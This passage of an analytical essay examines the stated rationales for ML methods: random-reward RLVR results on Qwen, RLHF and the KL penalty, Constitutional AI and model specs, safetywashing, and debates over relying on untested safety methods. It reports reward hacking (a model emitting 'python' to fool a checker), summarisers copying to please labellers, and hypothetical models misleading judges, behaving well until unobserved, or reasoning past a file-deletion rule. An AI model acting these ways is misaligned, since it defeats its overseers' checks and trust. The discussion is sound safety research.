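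That change would have added only about 10 points if code and plain language had each stayed as accurate as before, so it can't be the whole explanation. But the habit did affect accuracy. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered one Llama model's accuracy by 21.6 points.

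Part of the gain may not have required any learning. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the same team, reports that putting meaningless placeholder text before the questions improved the model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 percent over the standard prompt. The starting figure of 49.4 percent therefore understates what the untrained model could do, much as a badly tuned AdamW baseline makes a new optimiser look better.

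### Memorised questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model, and answered 53.6 percent of the problems correctly from the partial text. It completed none of the problems from a test published after its release.

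Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

They have strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of the test. Their second experiment is less decisive because the new problems were also of a different kind, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for long sums. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and locates layers of Qwen that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But its tests count any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion.

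Memorised mathematics can't explain every case. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), false rewards improved a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, and the model almost never wrote code for them before or after training. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in Llama models, but they mention another team that found no consistent improvement and sometimes a decline.

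### How random rewards could help

Rewarding answers by coin toss gives no information about which are right, and on average it pushes each answer's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training effect comes from *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can raise the probability of a word. If the limit is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 50 percent can gain 10 percentage points, while a word with a probability of 1 percent can gain only 0.2. Training could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed the limit, the results of random rewards varied by chance, with some runs improving and others getting worse.

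Chen and colleagues calculated how large this effect could be and concluded that it was too small to teach the model anything. In their view, clipping mainly makes a model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They pointed out that an accurate model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom reinforce a mistake. This seems to better explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model than why they help it. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that rewards for an answer's format and length still worked without clipping, but those rewards are not random, so they push the model in a consistent direction even without it.

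*Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work in its June 2025 summary. Its revised summary of February 2026 offers clipping as the explanation, although Chen and colleagues had disputed that explanation two months earlier.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test so far of whether the model itself matters. They compared two saved copies of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main training and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to use more selective data. They trained both copies on the same written answers with the same random rewards. The problems were newly generated, so neither copy could have memorised them.

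| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Best of 16 runs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference between the two copies must come from what each had already learned. That difference is hard to explain with any account based only on how many wrong answers happen to earn a reward.

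The best runs are easy to misread, though. One rose from 13.5 to 80 percent, but the average gain in its group was only 4.5 points. Identifying the best model also requires knowing the correct answers, so choosing the best of 16 runs uses information about correctness that the random rewards don't contain.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random strings of text. A copy that started at 20.5 percent reached 68.5 percent in its best run when the prompt asked it to solve a mathematical problem and show its reasoning. Without that instruction, it never rose above 23 percent. The model apparently needed a cue to start doing mathematics, and training could then strengthen what it did, even without a problem to solve.

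Correct rewards still matter, because a model that tolerates a lot of random error in its rewards can still be ruined by an error it can exploit. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers, describe one in which a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions. It reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards, but learned nothing when half were reversed. In another study, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent because the model learned to produce the word.

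The original rationale was therefore too simple. Results on new problems suggest that correct rewards probably do teach some models something, but a gain on a familiar test can't show this. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with false rewards as a control.

### Which explanations are worth having

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that researchers spend too much effort on puzzles that hardly ever arise in practice. One example is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to handle new ones. Researchers have found it mostly on small artificial problems. An explanation that covers only grokking may be true, but it wouldn't help an engineer train a large language model.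 Jeffares and van der Schaar would prefer researchers to use such puzzles to test broad theories of how networks learn, and to judge explanations partly by whether they help anyone build better systems.

Their argument doesn't apply to batch normalisation, which people use all the time. It applies better to random rewards, because nobody would choose to train a product with them. The random-reward experiments were still worthwhile by their standard, because the results exposed a weakness in how researchers had been testing useful methods.

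The standard is harder to apply in advance. Jeffares and van der Schaar credit another of their puzzles, *double descent*, with helping to change what researchers believe about overfitting. In double descent, a network's errors on new data rise as the network gets larger and then fall again. Some of the people who worked on it presumably just wanted to solve the puzzle, and discouraging them might have delayed the change in how researchers understand overfitting.

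### Why engineers adopted the methods

The design of batch normalisation gives evidence of why Ioffe and Szegedy developed it, though the noise experiment does not. They normalised each unit's value just before the step that makes the network non-linear, and explained that normalising the layer's inputs instead "would not eliminate the covariate shift". An earlier team had put a similar operation after that step, for a different purpose. The covariate shift rationale seems to have influenced at least the form of the method, even though it is probably wrong about the mechanism. Ioffe and Szegedy also had a more practical reason available, because researchers had known since the 1990s that networks train faster when their inputs have an average of zero and a standard spread.

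Engineers who took up the method later could see that it more than halved the number of training steps, which was reason enough to use it without a theory. Likewise, Gupta and Joshi attribute the appeal of verifiable rewards to their low cost, the absence of human labelling and a widespread belief that models could not easily cheat the checker. Random rewards also improve Qwen, but that gives someone who adopted RLVR to save money no reason to abandon it.

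An experiment on adoption would have to vary what engineers read instead of what a network computes. For example, a researcher could show two groups of engineers the same results for a new method, give only one group the rationale, and count how many in each group try it.

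## The reasons given for AI safety training

Companies that train language models have published reasons for their safety techniques when the techniques were invented, put into products, and revised. The dates of these statements help show which reasons came first. But most of the statements come from companies that sell the models, so they warrant as much caution as the statement Watt wrote for his lawyers.

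### Goals that are hard to write down

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so somebody has to define the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that many goals, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". An engineer can write a formula that roughly describes a clean table using a robot's sensor readings, but the robot will often score well without doing what anyone wanted. They connected this problem with wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, and said that solving it would greatly expand the uses of reinforcement learning, so safety and usefulness were both given as reasons from the beginning.

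Their solution was to learn the reward from people:

1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the system to earn a high predicted reward, and the cycle repeats with new clips.

The reward model treats each choice as a matter of probability. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, then

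P(first clip preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If one clip's reward is higher by 1, a person should choose it about 73 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. The backflip tests the paper's rationale better than its video games do, because a game already keeps score and nobody had a formula for a backflip. The paper's reason for not simply having the system copy demonstrations was that a person can't easily demonstrate movements for a robot with a very different body. That reason favoured the new method over an existing rival and was given before there was any commercial success to explain, so it very probably influenced the choice of method.

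The rationale assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it. This assumption caused problems when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Paid labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent of the time for news articles. But the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the original 71 percent of the time for the posts and 98 percent for the articles. The labellers even slightly preferred a program that always copied the first three sentences.

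Copying had an advantage, since a copied sentence is usually true. In a small check, 26 of 30 summaries of posts and 29 of 30 summaries of articles were accurate. The labellers' instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were also checking for copied text because it was a quick way to judge accuracy, and admitted that they hadn't noticed this in time. A good summary is still hard to define in a formula, so the result doesn't refute the 2017 rationale. But it shows that the method produces what the judges reward, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

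### From research to a product

In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in the service it sold to developers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first time the company had used its *alignment* research (research on getting models to do what people intend) in its product. The main technique was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which is Christiano's method applied to text. The company still gave a version of the 2017 reason, that the problems it wanted to solve were too complex and subjective for simple automatic measures.

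It now had other reasons as well. The earlier model, GPT-3, was awkward to use because it had learned to continue text from the internet. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old (Kahn 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues 2022) reports that labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, to those of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models were the full size, the labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time.

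The extra training also took little computation. The main reinforcement-learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

This is a commercial argument, and there is other evidence that commercial reasons mattered. Many of the training prompts came from customers, and Kahn noted that the service was OpenAI's only commercial product. But the company's alignment team did the work, and it had a safety reason for wanting a technique that didn't make models much worse at other tasks. Such a loss is called an *alignment tax*, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high one. They also described RLHF as a building block for several proposed ways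 of aligning systems more capable than people. Either set of reasons might have been enough by itself.

The two sets of reasons conflict when a customer asks for something harmful. InstructGPT usually complied. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues called this compliance perhaps their models' greatest limitation and left refusals for later work. OpenAI also reviewed customers' applications and offered content filters, so it wasn't relying on the model alone. Still, the design suggests that following customers' instructions came first in this version. The safety rationale had some basis too, because the training cut how often the models invented facts by about half, from 41 percent of the time to 21 percent, on tasks where they had to rely on a supplied text.

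The 2022 InstructGPT paper is good evidence of why OpenAI's researchers valued human feedback, but the models customers were using at the time were not trained with the method it describes. OpenAI had trained the earlier InstructGPT models, which customers had used since January 2021, only on demonstrations written by people. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the models released in January 2022 used a "similar but slightly different training method". This was supervised training on demonstrations and on outputs that labellers had given the top rating, without reinforcement learning. OpenAI could therefore sell a model trained on human ratings before it sold one trained with RLHF. After the release, outside researchers spent months blaming reinforcement learning for the odd habits of one of the January 2022 models.

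### The penalty for drifting

A language model that simply maximises the reward model's score can go badly wrong. In one of their tests, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for continuing a story in a positive tone. Without some restraint, the best strategy would have been incoherent text that the scorer happened to rate as very positive. They therefore made the model pay for moving away from the original model. For an answer y to a prompt x, the adjusted reward is

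R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would give this answer, and π(y|x) is the probability under the model in training. If training has made an answer more likely than it was, the model loses reward for giving it. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the answers the model in training gives is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

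The best possible model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the better one's reward is higher by 1. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by e², or about 7.4. The better answer's probability therefore rises from 50 percent to 7.4/8.4, or 88 percent. Without a penalty, training would push it to 100 percent. The best probability is 88 percent because it gives the highest average reward minus the penalty. If the rewards are 1 and 0, this is 0.72 at 88 percent, compared with 0.50 if the model stays as it was and 0.65 at 100 percent.

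Ziegler and colleagues gave three practical reasons for the penalty when they introduced it into their method. It keeps the model's answers varied. It also keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to predict people's choices, since the reward model's scores may be meaningless on other text. In the storytelling task, the labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

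They also said that they were following earlier work. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to compose melodies. A network that had only learned from existing tunes tended to produce melodies without a clear structure, so they rewarded it for following rules of music theory. But the rules didn't capture everything that makes a tune good, and they wanted to keep what the network had learned from real music. To do this they used *KL control*, a branch of control theory about maximising a reward while staying close to a "prior policy".

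The theory influenced the method that Jaques and colleagues built. The simplest way to use the original network would have been to add a bonus for notes to which it assigned high probability. Under that rule, the best composer always picks the same note in the same situation. Their version, derived from KL control, also has a term that rewards variety, so its best composer still chooses among several notes. The theory was therefore one of their reasons for using the method, alongside the practical one. A history that starts in 2019 would miss this and wrongly suggest that the theory came entirely afterwards.

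### The penalty as Bayesian inference

By 2022 the penalty was standard in training from human feedback. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, thought that few people understood the motivation for it. They proposed treating the original model as a prior, in the same sense as in Bayesian statistics, and the reward as evidence. The best model is then the posterior. The argument goes like this:

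1. Let the target π* be the original probabilities multiplied by e^(r/β), then divided by a constant Z so that they add up to 1.
2. It follows that r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z.
3. Substitute this into the average reward minus the penalty. The terms containing ρ cancel, which leaves β log Z − β KL(π, π*).
4. Since Z doesn't depend on the model in training, the only way to improve the result is to bring π closer to π*.

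In the example with two answers, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the evidence favours the better answer by 7.4 to 1, so the posterior odds are 7.4 to 1. This is the same calculation as before, described differently. Ziegler and colleagues had already published the formula for the best model in 2019 and used it to check how close their training came to the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof in an appendix and notes that the equivalence was also known in research that treats control as a kind of inference, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledged.

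Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Bayesian account explains where the penalty comes from, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) repeats the claim. The claim is mathematically right, since one can derive the penalty from the posterior, but Ziegler's group gave a different reason for using it. For most people who train language models, the Bayesian account is a later rationale, although a closely related theory had influenced Jaques.

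The Bayesian account has some value as a later rationale because it justifies the penalty without relying on faults in the reward model. Maximising even a perfect reward would leave a model that always gave the single highest-scoring answer, and people usually want some variety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the older reason, that a model may exploit errors in the reward model. An engineer who believed only this could drop the penalty after finding a reward with no errors, but one who accepted the Bayesian account would keep it.

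The Bayesian account also separates two mistakes, choosing the wrong target and failing to reach it. It suggests ways to reach a target without reinforcement learning. Suppose a company wants a model never to swear, and 10 percent of its answers contain a swear word. The target distribution gives those answers a probability of zero and divides the other probabilities by 0.9. The company can reach it exactly, with no further training, by discarding any answer that contains a swear word and drawing another.

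Korbak and colleagues then argued that the penalty explains the method's success better than the reward does. Reinforcement learning without the penalty makes a model's output repetitive or less fluent. Another technique, which moves a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning, works about as well as the method with the penalty. These results are good evidence that something has to preserve the original model's variety, but weaker evidence about the reward's importance, because the reward or some other statement of what people want also defines that technique's target.

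They acknowledged that the account offers little guidance on choices such as the value of β, which matters a great deal. In the example, the better answer gets 62 percent if β is 2 and more than 99.99 percent if β is 0.1. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the analyst's model of the data determines how strongly the data count, but here the engineer just picks β. They also acknowledged that the account doesn't explain why, as other researchers had found, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the drift.

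Tests support the penalty less than either rationale would suggest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that it often makes little difference compared with stopping the training once the model has drifted a certain distance. For the same amount of drift, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward. OpenAI also found that mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text preserved the model's other abilities better than making the penalty larger. These results don't show that drift is harmless, because stopping early limits it too. The usual training algorithm also limits how far the model can move at each step, so an ablation that removes only the explicit penalty leaves other restraints in place and can make restraint look less important than it is.

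### From a list of principles to explanations

Human feedback is slow to collect and includes no statement of what the labellers were rewarding. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried writing the standards down. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a short list of principles, and learns from the rewritten versions. It then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and the preference training uses these judgements in place of human judgements about harmfulness.

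The paper gives four motives:

- to find out whether AI systems can help people supervise other AI systems
- to train a model that is harmless without being evasive, and that explains why it objects to a request
- to make the principles behind its behaviour more transparent
- to let developers change the objective without collecting new human labels

The last of the four reasons needs hardly any testing, because the method is designed to work without human labels for harm. The four do not include the idea that a model will behave better if it knows the reasons for its principles. The second involves explanation, but only the model explaining itself to a user.

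That further reason became prominent in January 2026, when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. In its announcement, the company wrote that it had "come to believe" that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. It said that a model must generalise to show good judgement in unfamiliar situations. In the constitution, Anthropic compared Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom an employer trusts to use judgement instead of a checklist. It kept a few absolute prohibitions and tried to explain the reasoning behind them, hoping Claude would agree. Nolan (2026) quotes a spokesperson giving the same reason in nearly the same words as the announcement, so the interview adds little evidence.

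Anthropic used the new constitution before publishing it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that in late 2025 a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite much of a long document about its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic therefore had its reason by the time of the announcement, and may have had it earlier.

The length of the document is better evidence. It runs to more than 35,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments a model reads, and much of it is explanation. If Anthropic had thought a list of rules would work as well, it would have had little reason to train on such a long text. The explanations may also have been meant for the public, since Anthropic said the text had to serve as both a statement of ideals and training material. But by late 2025 the company was training on the text without having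 published it, so the explanations can't have been written only to impress readers.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has moved in a similar direction. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* justified the document mainly by its value to the public. It said that people needed a clear framework for how models should behave, and that the company wanted them to be able to understand AI and help shape it. These reasons resemble the third motive in the 2022 paper. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI said it was also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

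OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar reasons within a year of each other, but they may not have reached them independently, since OpenAI's staff could read Anthropic's constitution and researchers move between the companies. Both companies also changed their methods along with their reasons. The reasons for training on a short list of principles in 2022 don't establish whether to train on long explanations in 2026, and the success of the first method is only weak evidence for the second.

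### Testing whether explanations help

An experiment could test Anthropic's rationale. Researchers could train one copy of a model on examples of good behaviour, a second on the same examples with rules, and a third on the same examples with the rules and the reasons for them. They would then test all three on familiar situations and on ones that none of the training material covered. If explanations work as Anthropic hopes, the third copy should do about as well as the others on the familiar situations and better on the unfamiliar ones.

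The three kinds of material would have to be about equally long, because a model might do better simply from being trained on more text about good behaviour. A fourth copy of the model, trained on rules with irrelevant or mistaken reasons, would help to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of extra text. Such a test is unusual because the rationale is part of the training material, so researchers can remove it and see what happens. Most rationales are separate from the method they support. A doctor could ignore Fisher's argument, for example, and still randomise patients correctly.

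Both companies tie their reasons to how capable current models are, so a second prediction is that explanations should help a large model more than a small one. If explanations helped models of every size equally, or helped only when the test questions resembled the document, the comparison with a senior professional would be much less convincing.

Cushman similarly claimed that people who adopt a reason for a habit can apply it to cases the habit doesn't cover. The acid theory of scurvy shows the danger of extending a reason this way. A model that understands a rule only as a means to some end may wrongly conclude that the end doesn't require it, and abandon the rule. Suppose a company explains that its model must not delete files without permission because users might lose their work. If the model finds a backup copy, it may decide that the rule doesn't apply, even though the user also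 needs the original for a legal record. A plain prohibition would prevent this mistake. The absolute prohibitions that Anthropic kept make sense as protection against such errors where they would do the most harm.

### A rationale published before training

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct before using it in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Historians therefore have a rare opportunity to study the code before it is used. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get round the rules.

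Microsoft can't have fitted this rationale to the results of training on the code, because there weren't any. It had seen what other companies published, so the draft is an informed prediction. But anyone can compare the draft with the final version, so readers will be able to tell if a requirement disappears after models violate it. They can't do that when researchers drop a failed hypothesis without reporting it.

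The best evidence that the company acts because of the code would be a choice that goes against its other interests and that only the code explains, such as releasing a model that finishes fewer tasks because it stops rather than break a rule. Skinner argued that professed principles can affect what people do even if their motives are mixed, and a promise as specific as accepting shutdown could affect the company's conduct in the same way.

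### Safety scores that follow capability

More capable models tend to do better on many tests, including some meant to measure safety. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher safety score and credit its safety technique for the improvement.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this problem was. They combined the results of several capability tests into one general score for each of dozens of language models, then checked how closely the models' results on safety tests correlated with that score. Results on many safety tests correlated closely, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but results on others did not. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

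Two measures of *calibration*, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. One, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always 90 percent confident, and another is right 60 percent of the time and always 60 percent confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second has 0.24, only because the first is right more often. A measure that compares confidence with accuracy directly would give both the same score, and Ren and colleagues found that such a measure had little connection with general capability.

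A safety score that correlates with capability may still measure something valuable. People benefit when models repeat fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause. The correlation matters when judging how much a particular technique improved the score, which is best done by comparing models that differ only in that technique.

InstructGPT does fairly well by this standard. Ouyang and colleagues compared models built from the same GPT-3 design, so greater size can't explain the improvement in truthfulness. The models also made up facts less often and, when told to be respectful, produced about 25 percent less toxic text, but they showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. A general increase in ability would perhaps have improved all of these. However, an automatic method of scoring TruthfulQA had exaggerated the gains, and Ouyang and colleagues thank two other researchers for noticing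 this.

### Relying on a method before it has a record

Surgeons could adopt ether first and count the deaths afterwards. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI argue that developers can't treat safety training this way. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A record of success supports using a method in cases like those in the record.
2. The systems that matter most don't exist yet. They may do things that their supervisors can't evaluate, or behave well until they have an opportunity to do otherwise.
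3. Some of their failures could be impossible to reverse.
4. Developers therefore can't rely on trial and error with those systems. They need good grounds beforehand for thinking that a method will work.

A clean test record can't rule out rare failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure, so a model that passes them all could still plausibly have a rate that high. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures, which may be tolerable if each is a bad summary, but not if any one of them could be a disaster. The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the failure rate they can't confidently rule out doubles to about 0.6 percent.

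Relying on these figures still means assuming that the tests resemble later uses, which the argument disputes. Laudan's principle has the same weakness. The copying in Ziegler's summaries was harmless and easy to find once somebody counted the copied sentences, but when a system knows more than its judges, nobody may know what to count.

Another version of the argument is that people who train neural networks don't fully understand what they produce. They choose a design, a large quantity of data and a reward, but they don't write the resulting program and usually can't predict how it will behave in very different circumstances. On this view, they have methods that work but no theory that explains why. Training may produce something that correlates with the reward only in familiar conditions, as copying correlated with accuracy. Critics reply that engineers in many fields rely on high-level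 regularities without understanding every detail, so a safety method might not need a complete theory of what happens inside a network.

If success can't settle the matter, researchers have to rely more on other kinds of argument. One kind comes from computer science, where researchers often show that a problem is hard by showing that an easier version of it is hard. For example, if people can't reliably judge a model's answers to questions that experts have already settled, there is little reason to think they can judge answers that nobody can check. Researchers can test today how well people judge answers to the settled questions. Such arguments are better at ruling out methods than at showing that a method is safe, because passing the easier test doesn't guarantee passing the harder one.

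Ouyang and colleagues argued for learning by iteration. They chose to improve the alignment of existing models instead of "focusing abstractly on aligning AI systems that don't yet exist". They accepted that this leaves out problems that arise only with systems more capable than people, but thought researchers need feedback on what works to improve their techniques. Experience with preference training partly supports them. People had reasons to worry that judges would reward the wrong thing, but they learned what that wrong thing was and how to look for it by training a model and reading its summaries.

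Iteration also protects researchers when their theories are wrong. Batch normalisation had a plausible rationale that failed a direct test, and a safety method justified only by theory could have the same fault without anyone finding out. Someone who won't rely on a method's track record therefore still has to explain why their theory deserves more trust than the many plausible ones that turned out to be wrong. The best answer would be a prediction about current models that rival theories don't make.

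Opponents of iteration also worry that training a model to satisfy its judges hides its faults from them. A model that once produced obvious nonsense may start producing convincing nonsense, and its developers may become less careful. Supporters reply that researchers can study this danger by training a model with judges who lack some relevant knowledge, then having better-informed people check the results. If the model learns to mislead the judges, the checkers can measure how often it does so, and researchers can test remedies while the stakes are low. This method requires checkers who are better informed than the model.

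Developers can also try to keep failures reversible, which would weaken the third step of the argument. Anthropic's constitution generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims during the current period, because training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. Microsoft's requirement that models accept shutdown serves a similar purpose. The possibility of unnoticed flaws is a good reason for such a rule, even if the developers are wrong about much else. But developers also have to train models to follow the rule, so a model whose training has failed unnoticed may not have learned it.
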